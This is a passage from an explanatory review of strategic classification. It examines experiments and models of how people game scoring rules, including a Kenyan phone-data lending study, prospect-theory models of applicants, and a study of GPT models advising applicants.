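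People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who reported advanced technology skills found it 9 per cent easier than the rest, but this difference is fragile. When the researchers re-estimated it many times using one random week per person, the average estimate had the opposite sign.

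### Asking people instead

An institution that can't run such an experiment might ask people how others would respond. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describes a survey of 13 specialists and 158 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents were told that a typical person sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if paid 2 cents for each. The cost measured in the experiment implies about 57 more texts a week.

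The survey costs correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured ones. The 2025 paper reports that respondents generally predicted lower costs than the experiment found. But for all seven behaviours that the appendix compares directly, the survey costs are higher, and for sending texts they are about a hundred times as high. The way the researchers averaged the answers may partly explain this. They treated a prediction of no increase as an increase of a thousandth of a unit, which implies an enormous cost, so a few such answers could dominate the average.

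In a simulation, a rule trained on these poor survey estimates of costs still achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement that the measured costs made possible for income, but it brought no improvement for intelligence.

### A rule that allows for gaming

The ordinary rules in the experiment came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The researchers trained them on control weeks, when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. They also trained "strategy-robust" rules, which assume that people will respond. With a single feature, such a rule chooses the constant α and the weight β that minimise the average of

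(y − α − β(x₀ + β ÷ c))²,

where y is the amount the person should ideally receive. The weight appears twice because it determines both how the rule scores a behaviour and how far people change it.

If everyone changed by the same amount, the institution could correct for it by lowering the constant. Uneven responses are harmful because a high score may then reflect either a high income or skill at gaming the rule. The robust rules therefore tend to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. The ordinary rule for income deducted about 0.4 cents per text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.1. The weight on calls, which are harder to change, fell only from 0.63 to 0.54.

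The next table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error), in dollars, between what a rule paid and what it should have paid. It averages over all the targets, which included income, intelligence, marital status and technology skills.

| | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no incentive to change | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, predicted by the model | 7.78 | 4.02 |
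| Rule disclosed, observed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rules' error by 23 per cent. Switching to robust rules at disclosure would have limited the increase to 9.3 per cent. The 51-cent difference between the two kinds of disclosed rule is statistically significant (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents, which could easily be chance with fewer than 100 observations of each rule.

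The comparison has some weaknesses. Phone behaviour explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so even the better rules predicted both poorly. The researchers also favoured targets for which the two methods gave noticeably different rules, and they acknowledge that these targets may have been unusually easy to game.

Björkegren and colleagues had estimated the costs partly from the same people on whom they later tested the rules, which could have made the results look too good. A further check therefore left out people who had earlier faced a simple challenge for a behaviour in the rule. The robust rules still did better than the ordinary ones when disclosed, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68. But the ordinary rules had a larger error when hidden, $5.12, so disclosure does not appear to have made them less accurate. The $5.12 estimate is imprecise,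 with a standard error of 45 cents, but it makes the 23 per cent figure less secure than the advantage of the robust rules.

The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) put the loss from disclosure at 17 per cent for ordinary rules and 6 per cent for robust ones. The 2025 figures for the same comparison are 23 and 11 per cent. (The 9.3 per cent above compares disclosed robust rules with hidden ordinary ones.) The robust rules lose less in both versions, but they still lose something, so "robust" describes them better than the title of the 2020 preprint, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

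### High costs or misunderstanding?

The experiment does not test whether people best-respond, because the model assumes that they do and uses this assumption to calculate how hard it is for them to change their behaviour. If someone barely reacts to a reward, researchers using the model would infer that the behaviour is hard for that person to change. But the person may have misread the message, forgotten about it or not known how to raise their score.

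Suppose a person's true cost for texts is 0.04 and they earn 1 cent per text. Their best response is to send 25 extra texts. If they think the reward is half a cent, they send 12.5, and the researcher infers a cost of 0.08, at which 12.5 would be the best response. The person actually misses a quarter of the available gain, and a clearer message would fix the mistake.

Some of the estimated costs can't be taken literally. The estimate for average call duration is about 3.1 million, which implies that making one's average call one second longer costs roughly $15,500. Almost no one would find an extra second of talking that difficult. The researchers could not detect a response, and their procedure turned this into a very high cost. Perhaps call lengths vary too much from week to week for a small change to show, or perhaps people didn't know how to raise an average. The same doubt applies to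 the finding that complex behaviours are harder to manipulate than simple ones, since complex behaviours are also harder to understand.

In focus groups, people had trouble with decimals and complicated arithmetic, so the researchers rewrote the formulas in whole numbers and added the calculator. New participants also practised on a mock challenge. But neither the paper nor the appendix reports a test of whether participants understood the rules they faced.

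Comparing hidden and disclosed rules gives the best evidence on understanding. The researchers assigned disclosure at random, so changing behaviour should have been about equally hard in both groups, and any difference in behaviour should come from what people knew. When the rules were hidden, 61 per cent of the estimated changes went against the incentive, compared with about a quarter when the rules were disclosed.

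Disclosure seems to have worked mainly by correcting wrong guesses about the rule. The share of changes that went significantly in the wrong direction fell from 21 to 3.5 per cent, while the share significantly in the right direction rose only from 14 to 17 per cent. People who had to guess were often mistaken, as in the laboratory experiments.

The next table compares the response to the income challenge with what the estimated costs predict for a typical person. Each prediction is the ordinary rule's reward for a behaviour divided by that behaviour's cost. Standard errors are in brackets.

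| Behaviour | Reward (cents) | Predicted weekly change | Observed, rule hidden | Observed, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +1.3 | −4.7 (8.3) | +13.7 (12.9) |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | +12.5 (13.4) | −17.5 (11.0) |
| Texts received | +0.065 | +1.8 | +17.4 (22.1) | −6.5 (18.8) |

In the weeks when the rule was hidden, people made fewer calls even though the rule rewarded calls, so a cost of making calls estimated from those weeks would be negative. The method therefore needs participants who know the rule. When the rule was disclosed, calls and texts sent changed in the predicted direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the changes were the predicted size.

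Participants also had little reason to work out exactly how much to change their behavior. The message advertised up to $10, but under the estimated costs, the best response to this rule would earn a typical person less than 3 cents a week more than ignoring it. They could reasonably have left their phone habits unchanged.

### Checks that don't settle it

Björkegren and colleagues test two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. This implies that behaviour changes in proportion to the reward, which it roughly did. The second is that people who are good at changing one behaviour are equally good at changing the others. If so, people's responses should differ most for the behaviours that are easiest to change on average, and this was also roughly true.

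Both tests support the model as a description of behaviour, but inattention could produce the same patterns. Suppose half the participants ignore their challenges and the other half best-respond. The average response is then half the best response at every reward. It is still proportional to the reward, but the inferred cost is twice the true cost. The gap between those who respond and those who don't is also largest for the behaviours that are easiest to change.

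People responded less to penalties than to rewards, which the model does not predict. They may have found deductions confusing, but the limits on payments may also explain the difference. One challenge started at 100 shillings and deducted 3 for each call received during working hours. Since nobody could get less than 50, the payment reached its minimum at the 17th call, and a person who usually received 30 calls would have gained nothing by avoiding a few.

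The upper limit on payments had a similar effect. At the highest reward rate, about one person in ten would have reached the maximum payment without changing anything. Doing nothing was their best response, but the model has no payment limits, so under it their inaction implies high costs.

### When the average looks rational

A model that assumes best responses can predict the average well even if no participant best-responds. Suppose again that the true cost for texts is 0.04 and the reward is 1 cent. Half the participants think the reward is 2 cents and send 50 extra texts, while the other half miss the message and send none. The average is 25, which is the best response, so the researcher infers the correct cost. But each participant in the first half earns 50 cents for texts that cost them 50 cents, and those in the second half earn nothing, so nobody gains. Had they all understood the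 reward, each would have gained 12.5 cents.

According to the paper's discussion of noisy beliefs, uncertainty about the rule does not change average behaviour if people are indifferent to risk and their beliefs about the reward are correct on average. Systematic errors don't necessarily make the predictions wrong either. If everyone acts on half the true reward, the estimated costs are twice the true costs, but predictions based on them are still correct for a new rule if people underestimate its reward to the same extent.

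An institution that wants to predict its rule's accuracy also needs to know how much people differ. Björkegren and colleagues checked how well different versions of the model predicted the ranking of the disclosed rules by actual error. A version with no unexplained differences between people did no better than assuming that nobody would respond. Allowing for a moderate amount of such variation improved the predicted ranking considerably. The variation may come from real differences in how hard it is for people to change their behavior, from differences in attention or understanding, or from all of these, and the robust rule can be designed without knowing which.

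The model was much worse at predicting the size of the errors for ordinary rules. It predicted that disclosure would raise them to $7.78, but they reached only $4.64. People may have understood the simple challenges better than the three-part formulas, in which case costs estimated from the challenges would lead the model to overstate the response to the formulas. The researchers may also have assumed too much variation between people, or the payment limits may have discouraged extreme responses. To help check whether misunderstanding contributed, the researchers could have asked participants how much ten more calls would earn them under the formula they had just read.

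## Behavioural models fitted to human responses

In Kenya, the researchers assumed that people best-respond and estimated their costs from their behaviour. Lv and colleagues instead assume that people have particular psychological biases and estimate how strong each one is. Their model comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. In two tasks it predicted human responses much better than a rational model. But it was compared only with the rational model, so we can't tell whether the biases explain the improvement.

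Lv's model keeps much of the old approach, including its focus on individual decisions. Jagadeesan and colleagues explain that economists hoped basing policies on models of such decisions would help them better anticipate how people would react. Lv's applicants still maximise an objective, but that objective includes their biases.

### Gains, losses and distorted chances

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they expected. Lv and colleagues give each person a number between 0 and 1 for how close they already are to acceptance, where 1 means that they meet the threshold. People know this number only roughly, like a student who leaves an exam thinking they scored "around 70–80". The model therefore rounds it to one of a few levels, usually 0.2 apart, and uses the rounded number, r, as the reference point. Acceptance counts as 1 and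 rejection as 0, so acceptance is a gain of 1 − r and rejection is a loss of r, which is larger for people with a higher reference point.

Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. If they weigh 1.25 times as much, a loss of 8 feels like 10 and outweighs a gain of 9. In the model, this multiplier is κ, and its default is 2.25, the value Tversky and Kahneman estimated from gambles in 1992. Two exponents, α for gains and β for losses, make each further unit matter less than the one before.

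The last bias concerns the probability of acceptance, p. People act on a distorted version of it,

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With the default γ of 0.7, people treat a 5 per cent chance as 11 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as 86 per cent. Ebrahimi and colleagues also use a γ, but theirs distorts the feature weights, which this model leaves unchanged.

Putting these together, a person who changes their features at a cost c gets

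U = w(p)(1 − r)^α − κw(1 − p)r^β − κλc^β,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. The cost counts as a loss, so κ multiplies it too.

The model reduces to the rational one when α, β, κ and γ all equal 1. The utility is then p(1 − r) − (1 − p)r − λc, which simplifies to p − r − λc. Since r is the same whatever the person does, they weigh only the chance of acceptance against the cost. Expectations therefore change behaviour only when at least one of the other biases is present.

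### What the biases change

Suppose an applicant knows the rule exactly, so that p is 0 below the boundary and 1 on it. The curve leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and the applicant should move if

κλc^β < (1 − r)^α + κr^β.

The right-hand side is the value of being accepted. The table shows this value for the default parameters with λ = 1, with the cost equal to the distance moved. A rational person would then move any distance below 1 to be accepted.

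| Reference point r | Value of getting in | Longest distance worth covering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.85 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.97 |

People who think they have no chance give up much sooner than a rational person would, while those who think they are close to being accepted behave almost rationally. Lv and colleagues wanted to capture this discouragement.

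But the pattern depends on λ, and they report no value for it. With λ = 0.5, a rational person would cover a distance of up to 2. Someone with r = 0 would still stop at 0.85, but someone with r = 0.8 would go as far as 2.6, because an exponent below 1 gives long distances relatively less weight. So the same biases can make people try too little or too much.

If the outcome is uncertain, the curve also implies that people will overshoot to remove the last bit of doubt. Going from a 95 per cent chance to certainty feels like a gain of 14 percentage points, while going from 50 to 55 per cent feels like a gain of 3.

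In the model, none of this affects how people divide their effort among features. Once an applicant has decided how much total effort to make, everything else in the formula improves as the chance of acceptance rises, so the applicant should make whichever change raises that chance most. A rational person making the same total effort would choose the same change. The model therefore can't explain the main mistake in the college task, which was giving the most important feature too few hours.

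(It could do so if p reflected a mistaken belief about the rule. Lv and colleagues do say that people estimate p from past outcomes without seeing the classifier, but their formulas take it from the classifier itself.)

Some of the behaviour that motivates the model also has simpler explanations. Lv and colleagues describe an investment of $10,000 with a 60 per cent chance of gaining $20,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing the whole stake. They say a rational model predicts that everyone will accept, but in practice someone with $100,000 in savings might invest and someone with $20,000 might refuse. But in standard economics, a dollar can matter more to a poorer person. If the value of having W dollars is −1/W, a common choice, the richer person should invest and the poorer one should refuse, even without assuming a reference point or distorted probabilities.

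### Estimating biases from noisy choices

To fit the model, Lv and colleagues need to know how likely each observed response is under a given set of parameters. A strict best response is no use for this, because a single person who did anything else would rule the parameters out. They therefore assume that people choose from a short list of possible changes, including no change, and usually but not always pick a good one:

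probability of an option = exp(τU) ÷ the sum of exp(τU) over all options.

This is the softmax rule, which economists also use in random utility models. If τ is 0, every option is equally likely. As τ grows, the choice approaches the best response.

The college applicant in the first section had six options, ranging from the best response, worth 224 units after costs, to stopping short, which lost 256. Under this rule, the lower an option's payoff, the less likely the applicant is to choose it. With τ = 0.005, the probabilities are 30 per cent for the best response, 27 for working only on the résumé, 15 each for raising both documents equally and for going too far, 10 for doing nothing and 3 for stopping short. With τ = 0.05, the probability of the best response rises to 77 per cent, and working only on the résumé accounts for nearly all the rest.

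Jagadeesan and colleagues instead assume the noise is in people's beliefs about the classifier, so people stop short of the boundary about as often as they overshoot it. Under the softmax rule with τ = 0.005, our applicant overshoots more than five times as often as they stop short. Data on where people stop could therefore help distinguish random choices from random beliefs.

The estimation then searches for the values of α, β, κ and γ that make the observed responses most probable. The result can depend on the list of options, because adding several similar options makes that kind of response more likely under the model. Lv and colleagues say only that the list contains feasible changes close to the starting point, and they don't report τ.

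### The test on human data

Lv and colleagues compared their model with a rational one on the hiring and medical data mentioned earlier. They measured classification accuracy and the average distance between the features each person ended up with and those the model predicted.

| | Hiring, rational | Hiring, prospect theory | Medical, rational | Medical, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 68.4 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
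| Mean distance from human response | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.267 | 0.181 |

The prospect-theory model halves the distance between predicted and actual behaviour in the hiring task and cuts it by about a third in the medical one. The distance is the more relevant measure here because it compares the two directly.

A model with four adjustable biases will usually match the responses it was fitted to better than a model without them, even if the biases aren't real. The usual safeguard is to fit the model to some people's responses and test it on other people's. Lv and colleagues say they used ten-fold cross-validation, a procedure of this kind, in their main experiments, but they describe no split for the human data. They also give error margins for the main experiments but not for the results on human data.

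The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because Lv and colleagues don't say what label the classifier had to predict. The label could be whether each participant was truly qualified, or whether their response was enough to get them accepted. They also don't say how common each label was. If 70 per cent of people had the same label, a classifier that gave everyone that label would beat the rational model in the hiring task.

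### Other models that might do as well

The rational model in this comparison has no random error, no misperceived weights and apparently no costs fitted to the participants. Adding any of these might have brought its predictions closer to the human responses. For example, if people changed their features less than the model predicted, a rational model with higher costs would also have fitted better. A κ of 2.2 more than doubles the weight on costs, so the prospect-theory model may fit better for that reason alone.

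If the hiring and medical tasks had made participants spend a fixed budget, as the college task did, and both models had taken this into account, the models would have predicted the same response and neither could have fit the responses better. So either those two tasks let people choose how much to change, or the models ignored the budget.

One alternative model that could be compared on the college task assumes that people see the true weights, have no bias and choose among whole-hour plans by the softmax rule, with the final score as the utility. If τ is about 0.06 per point, a plan that scores 10 points less than another is a little over half as likely to be chosen. For the unbalanced two-feature version, the model then predicts an average of 5.9 hours on the résumé, which matches the published average of 5.87 if that figure covers all 24 participants. It also predicts that about three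 of the 24 would find the best plan (five did) and about three would put all their hours into the résumé (three did).

So random error can reproduce an average that looks like a systematic bias. But the same amount of error predicts that only about a third of people would choose one of the optimal plans in the balanced version, whereas 21 of 27 did. Equal splitting explains the 21 optimal choices, but not the five people who found the best plan in the unbalanced version. A mixture of equal splitters and people who make random errors would be a serious alternative to prospect theory, with fewer parameters.

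### Estimates that hardly move

The fitted parameters are all very close to the defaults. The table also includes two fits to simulated people, whom Lv and colleagues created from the Adult data set of census records.

| | α | β | κ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.25 | 0.70 |
| Fitted to hiring task | 0.79 | 0.73 | 2.18 | 0.72 |
| Fitted to medical task | 0.81 | 0.70 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
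| Simulated, 20 per cent rational | 0.78 | 0.72 | 2.20 | 0.74 |
| Simulated, 60 per cent rational | 0.78 | 0.76 | 2.05 | 0.70 |
| Fully rational | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People may respond to classifiers with the same biases they show when gambling, but the search would also produce estimates like these if it started at the default values and the data did little to constrain the parameters. Lv and colleagues report neither the starting values nor the uncertainty of the estimates.

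The simulations make the second explanation more plausible. When the share of rational people rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the estimates should move noticeably towards 1. But κ falls only from 2.20 to 2.05, and γ falls from 0.74 to 0.70, which means more distortion rather than less. The same pattern appears in the other three simulated data sets. An estimate of bias that barely changes when most of the population becomes rational isn't measuring much, though Lv and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the method is robust. A better check would be to simulate people with known parameters far from the defaults and see whether the method recovers them.

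Lv and colleagues also report the human parameters inconsistently. In the appendix that compares the two models, they list a single set of parameters for both human tasks, the same set they fitted to the simulated population with 20 per cent rational people. In a later appendix, they give the separate estimates for hiring and medicine shown above, with exactly the same accuracies. The first set may be a copying error. Different parameters could produce identical accuracies, because accuracy hardly changes with the parameters in their main experiments. For the same reason, high accuracy is poor evidence for any particular values.

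### Simulated people in the main experiments

Most of the paper's results come from simulated responses rather than human ones. The main experiments use six data sets on subjects such as credit-card defaults, diabetes and spam. Five contain real records, but those records don't show anyone responding to the classifiers in the experiments. Lv and colleagues simulated the responses by dividing people into groups with slightly different biases, such as κ = 1.80 and γ = 0.65 in one group and κ = 2.25 and γ = 0.75 in another.

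With these biased agents, the prospect-theory classifier was 82.4 per cent accurate on the credit-card data, and the rational one 69.5 per cent. This shows that anticipating people's biases helps if they have the biases anticipated. It can't show that they do, because the simulated agents follow the theory built into the classifier.

The same applies to the experiments that remove one bias from the model at a time. Each removal lowers accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Lv and colleagues conclude that all three biases contribute, but they had built all three into the agents.

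### Advice from language models

Some applicants will ask a chatbot what to do. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compares the advice of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) with the theoretical best response. A revised version of the paper added GPT-5, in its August 2025 release.

The study used real data sets to create 1,000 simulated people in each of five scenarios: hiring, personal income, law school admission, loans and public assistance. Each language model received a person's profile and a description of the task, but not the scoring rule. It had to weigh the benefit against the cost and recommend how much effort the person should put into each feature.

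The theoretical agents did know the rule, at least approximately. They maximised their score minus half the sum of their squared efforts, so they had no threshold to stop at. Because the underlying scoring rule was linear, all 1,000 agents chose the same efforts.

The table shows the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how unevenly the average effort was spread. Unevenness is the variance of the effort sizes across features, with zero meaning an equal split. (These variances are recalculated from the published average efforts, because some of the printed figures for GPT-5 don't match them.)

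| Scenario | Score rise, theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Unevenness, theory | Unevenness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 | 0.152 | 0.061 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.084 | 0.000 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.287 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 | 0.140 | 0.111 |

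Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model reasonably approximates the behaviour of people who follow this advice. That conclusion is fair for law school and public assistance, but not for loans, where following GPT-5's advice achieved almost nothing.

GPT-5's advice raised scores more than the theoretical response did in hiring and law school. The score leaves out the cost of following the advice, so a higher score doesn't make the advice better. In law school, people who followed GPT-5 incurred at least 24 per cent more cost for a score only 0.002 higher. Its higher scores in hiring are harder to explain, because GPT-5 recommended less effort on average for computer skills, by far the most valuable feature under the rule.

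The loan results come from GPT-5's wrong guess about the lender's formula. The theoretical agents put most of their effort into taking out more real-estate loans and some into lowering their monthly income, because the formula rewarded both. GPT-5 told people to earn more, reduce their debts relative to income and use less of their available credit, which most borrowers would consider sensible. This advice may even have made them better borrowers. When Xie and colleagues used a neural network instead of the lender's formula to estimate people's true likelihood of repaying, GPT-5's advice improved this measure by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response.

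GPT-5 spread effort more evenly than the theory predicts in every scenario except law school, where it put nearly everything into the admission test and almost nothing into grades. For personal income, it divided the average effort almost equally between education and working hours, although the theoretical agents put more than twice as much into education. The average could look balanced even if GPT-5 told half the people to study and the other half to work longer, and Xie and colleagues do find that the language models gave different people different advice.

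### Why this isn't evidence about people

GPT-5's even spread of effort resembles the even splits in the college task, but the two could have different causes. College participants saw the weights and still spread their hours too evenly. The language models had to guess the weights, and spreading effort can be a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know the rule. Xie and colleagues studied only language models' decisions here and leave a comparison with human responses to future work.

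The simulations matter for institutions if applicants follow such advice. Everyone who uses the same model could then make the same mistakes, which would otherwise vary from person to person. For example, thousands of a lender's applicants might reduce their credit use at once, regardless of what the lender's formula rewards.

A model of how applicants behave when they take advice from a language model might also go out of date quickly. For law school, GPT-4o recommended an average effort of 0.345 on grades and 0.899 on the admission test, while GPT-5 recommended 0.043 and 1.115. An institution that had estimated its applicants' "biases" while they were using GPT-4o would have had to estimate them again after they switched to GPT-5, even though the applicants hadn't changed.

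An experiment could test how far people follow a chatbot's advice by repeating the college task and giving half the participants access to one. The researchers would need to record both the advice and the final allocation, since someone who asks for a plan may still move an hour or two to the feature they were worried about.

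## What the decision-maker loses by assuming rational agents

People who misread a rule may fall short of it, give up too early or do more than they need to. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that these mistakes can hurt the institution, even though they make applicants worse at beating its classifier, because some of the people who fail to game the rule are people it would have wanted to accept.

### Who falls short

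In their model, each person is either qualified or unqualified, and changing features doesn't alter that. The institution gains u⁺ for each qualified person it accepts and loses u⁻ for each unqualified one.

Misperceived weights can't get anyone in who would have failed by responding rationally with the same budget, because the best response is the cheapest way in. They can only keep people out. If the rule stays the same, the institution's gain from having biased applicants instead of rational ones is therefore

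u⁻ × (unqualified people kept out) − u⁺ × (qualified people kept out).

The institution benefits if this is positive and loses if it is negative. (The printed version of the result, Proposition 2, has the two conditions the wrong way round, but the proof has them right.)

In the earlier example, a college gives the résumé a weight of 0.8 and the cover letter 0.2, but its applicants believe the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Applicants who start with 40 for the résumé and 60 for the cover letter fall just short, while those who start with 60 and 20 overshoot and get in. Suppose 100 applicants start at each point, and u⁺ and u⁻ are both 1. The table shows two colleges with different applicants.

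| | Start at (40, 60): qualified / unqualified | Start at (60, 20): qualified / unqualified | College's result, rational applicants | College's result, biased applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 20 / 80 | 60 / 40 | −40 | +20 |
| College B | 60 / 40 | 20 / 80 | −40 | −60 |

Both colleges have 80 qualified applicants and 120 unqualified ones, all of whom would get in if they were rational. The bias keeps out 100 applicants at each college, with the same starting points, but they are mostly unqualified at College A and mostly qualified at College B. To tell whether clumsy gaming helps it, a college therefore has to know whether its qualified applicants tend to be the ones with strong cover letters, not just how many applicants make mistakes.

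If a bad admission did three times as much harm as a good one did good, College B would also benefit from the bias, by 3 × 40 − 60 = 60. Lenders often face this kind of imbalance, because one default can wipe out the profit from several good loans.

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran simulations with 20,000 people and an institution that ignores gaming when it chooses its rule. They found that the institution can do worse or better with biased applicants than with rational ones. Unqualified people average 20 on one feature and 30 on the other. The institution does worse with biased applicants when qualified people average 20 and 40, and better when they average 30 and 50.

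### Ignoring the bias

The bias and the failure to account for it can hurt different institutions. Suppose each college could switch to a stricter rule that keeps out all 200 of these applicants and changes nothing for anyone else, which would give a result of 0. A college that assumes rational applicants expects −40 from its current rule, so it switches. College A, which benefits from the bias, thereby gives up the +20 it would have earned. College B, which the bias hurts, avoids a loss of 60, so its wrong assumption does no damage.

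An institution that knows its applicants' biases exactly can never do worse than one that wrongly assumes they are rational, since it could always choose the same rule. But it may still do worse than it would with rational applicants, as happens in a third simulation by Ebrahimi and colleagues, even though the institution there knows the bias and adjusts its rule optimally. They attribute the higher loss to applicants who would be accepted under only one of the two optimal rules, the one for biased applicants or the one for rational applicants. Most of these applicants were qualified.

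### Over-defence and under-defence

A college that expects gaming can compensate by raising its threshold. Suppose the qualified applicants are those who start with at least 60 points. Acceptance is worth 600 units, as before, so rational applicants will close a gap of up to about 20 points, and the college sets its threshold at 80. An applicant who starts at 60 then spends 588 units to get in, while one who starts at 59 would have to spend 649 and doesn't try. The college accepts the right people, but many of them spend heavily to get in.

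Now suppose only 30 per cent of applicants respond. Of 100 qualified people who start between 60 and 80, the college rejects 70. Lv and colleagues call it over-defence when a classifier turns away qualified people because it guards against gaming that doesn't happen. With a threshold of 60, the college would accept all 100, but it would also accept 30 of every 100 unqualified people who start between 40 and 60. If the two groups are the same size and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the higher threshold is better only if more than half of applicants respond.

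A lower threshold also saves qualified applicants money and effort. Someone who starts at 66 spends 288 units to reach a threshold of 80 but nothing if the threshold is 60. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' third simulation, qualified applicants as a group do better when applicants are biased, because the institution moves its boundary. Some get in without the effort they would otherwise have needed. Others would have been too far from the old boundary to try, but are already past the new one. If the institution had kept its rule, the bias would have made applicants worse off.

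Under-defence is the opposite error, which occurs when people do more to get accepted than the classifier allows for. An unqualified applicant who starts at 55 would have to spend 919 units to reach 80, which is more than admission is worth, so the college doesn't expect them to try. But an applicant who dreads rejection might do it anyway and get in.

Lv and colleagues describe under-defence mainly as overshooting, but overshooting can't cause it under a simple threshold rule. Anyone who makes the rational move is already accepted, and going further in the same direction doesn't change a linear threshold's decision. Their proof requires the classifier to decide differently at the rational point and the point beyond it. Under a linear threshold, the harm must therefore come from people the rational model predicts would stay where they were.

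Their result on over-defence also becomes simpler with a threshold. Everyone who gives up when a rational person would have moved is rejected instead of accepted, so the classifier's error rate rises by

share of people who give up × (1 − 2 × share of those people who are unqualified).

If 10 per cent of applicants give up and 30 per cent of those are unqualified, the error rate rises by 4 percentage points, but it falls if most of those who give up are unqualified. This is Ebrahimi and colleagues' condition again, with equal stakes. Lv and colleagues consider a rise typical in practice, but whether the error rate rises depends on who gives up.

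### How large the losses are in simulations

Lv and colleagues trained one classifier on the assumption that people are rational and another on the assumption that they follow prospect theory. They then tested both on simulated people of each kind. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Rational classifier, rational people | Rational classifier, biased people | Prospect-theory classifier, rational people | Prospect-theory classifier, biased people |
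|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.5 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 81.5 |
| Credit-card default | 76.1 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 82.4 |
| Diabetes | 70.3 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 74.5 |
| German credit | 74.3 | 68.2 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| Spam | 83.9 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 89.3 |
| Synthetic payments | 81.6 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |

A classifier designed for rational agents does 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points worse when people are biased than when they are rational. With biased people, it also does 9 to 13 points worse than one designed for those biases, and this larger gap is the loss from wrongly assuming rationality.

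The reverse mistake seems to do much less harm. When people are rational, the prospect-theory classifier is at most 3.2 points worse than the one that assumes rationality, and on three data sets it is about a point better. Those advantages are probably noise, since they are within the reported error margins and a classifier trained for the wrong behaviour shouldn't beat one trained for the right behaviour.

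On every data set, the prospect-theory classifier is also more accurate with biased people than the rational classifier is with rational people. These simulated biases therefore made accurate classification easier for an institution that knew about them, unlike the bias in Ebrahimi and colleagues' third simulation.

All these figures depend on the biases that Lv and colleagues built into both the simulated people and the better classifier. People with weaker biases would behave more as the rational model predicts and should cause smaller losses. People who misperceive the weights might cause losses that neither classifier accounts for.

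Lv and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the loss. If a model is wrong about what 5 per cent of people do, a classifier trained on it is at most 10 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. The proof assumes that people's responses stay fixed when the classifier changes, which is a strong simplification in this field. A better behavioural model lowers the limit but doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

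### Planning for imperfect responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues recommend designing for the "noisy" people described earlier, who best-respond to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. They prove that, with one feature and a cost proportional to distance, the most accurate threshold for noisy people imposes a lower social burden than the most accurate threshold for rational people. Social burden is the average cost to a qualified person of getting accepted. In their simulations, this burden falls further as people's errors grow.

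The difference matters because stricter rules burden applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that the social burden always rises when an institution gains by making its boundary more conservative. It also shows that this burden can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups.

Noisy responses also make retraining more stable. Many institutions update their classifier on the latest data without predicting behaviour. If everyone is rational, retraining can settle on a threshold that no longer needs changing. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, at least with one feature, no such threshold exists if even a small random fraction of people never respond and the rest are rational.

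Suppose a college sets a high admission threshold. Rational applicants who start just below it raise their scores to meet it, so the only people left just below are those who never game. The college can trust their scores, so it lowers the threshold to admit the qualified ones. The next year's rational applicants respond to the lower threshold, too many unqualified people get in, and the college raises it again. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the threshold swung back and forth when only 1 per cent of them never responded. When responses are noisy, some applicants who game also end up just below the threshold, and the swings are much smaller.

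The noisy model has one main parameter, the size of the errors, which an institution can estimate from experiments on individuals before it deploys a classifier. This simplicity depends on assuming that errors average out to zero. If most applicants underrate the most important feature, as they seemed to in the college task, the model will be wrong about who falls short.

Training on measured responses avoids having to choose a theory of people's errors. The Kenyan experiment did this with some success, although its rules were slightly less accurate when nobody had a reason to game them. The institution doesn't have to study everyone. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that if nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth, only people close enough to the boundary to reach it with that much effort can affect the result.

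Even so, responses are hard to measure. The institution needs to know people's features before and after they respond, but it normally sees only what they submit. The measurements can also go out of date as people gain experience or find better advice. And small payments in an experiment may not produce the same effort as a real loan or college place.

### Explaining the rule better

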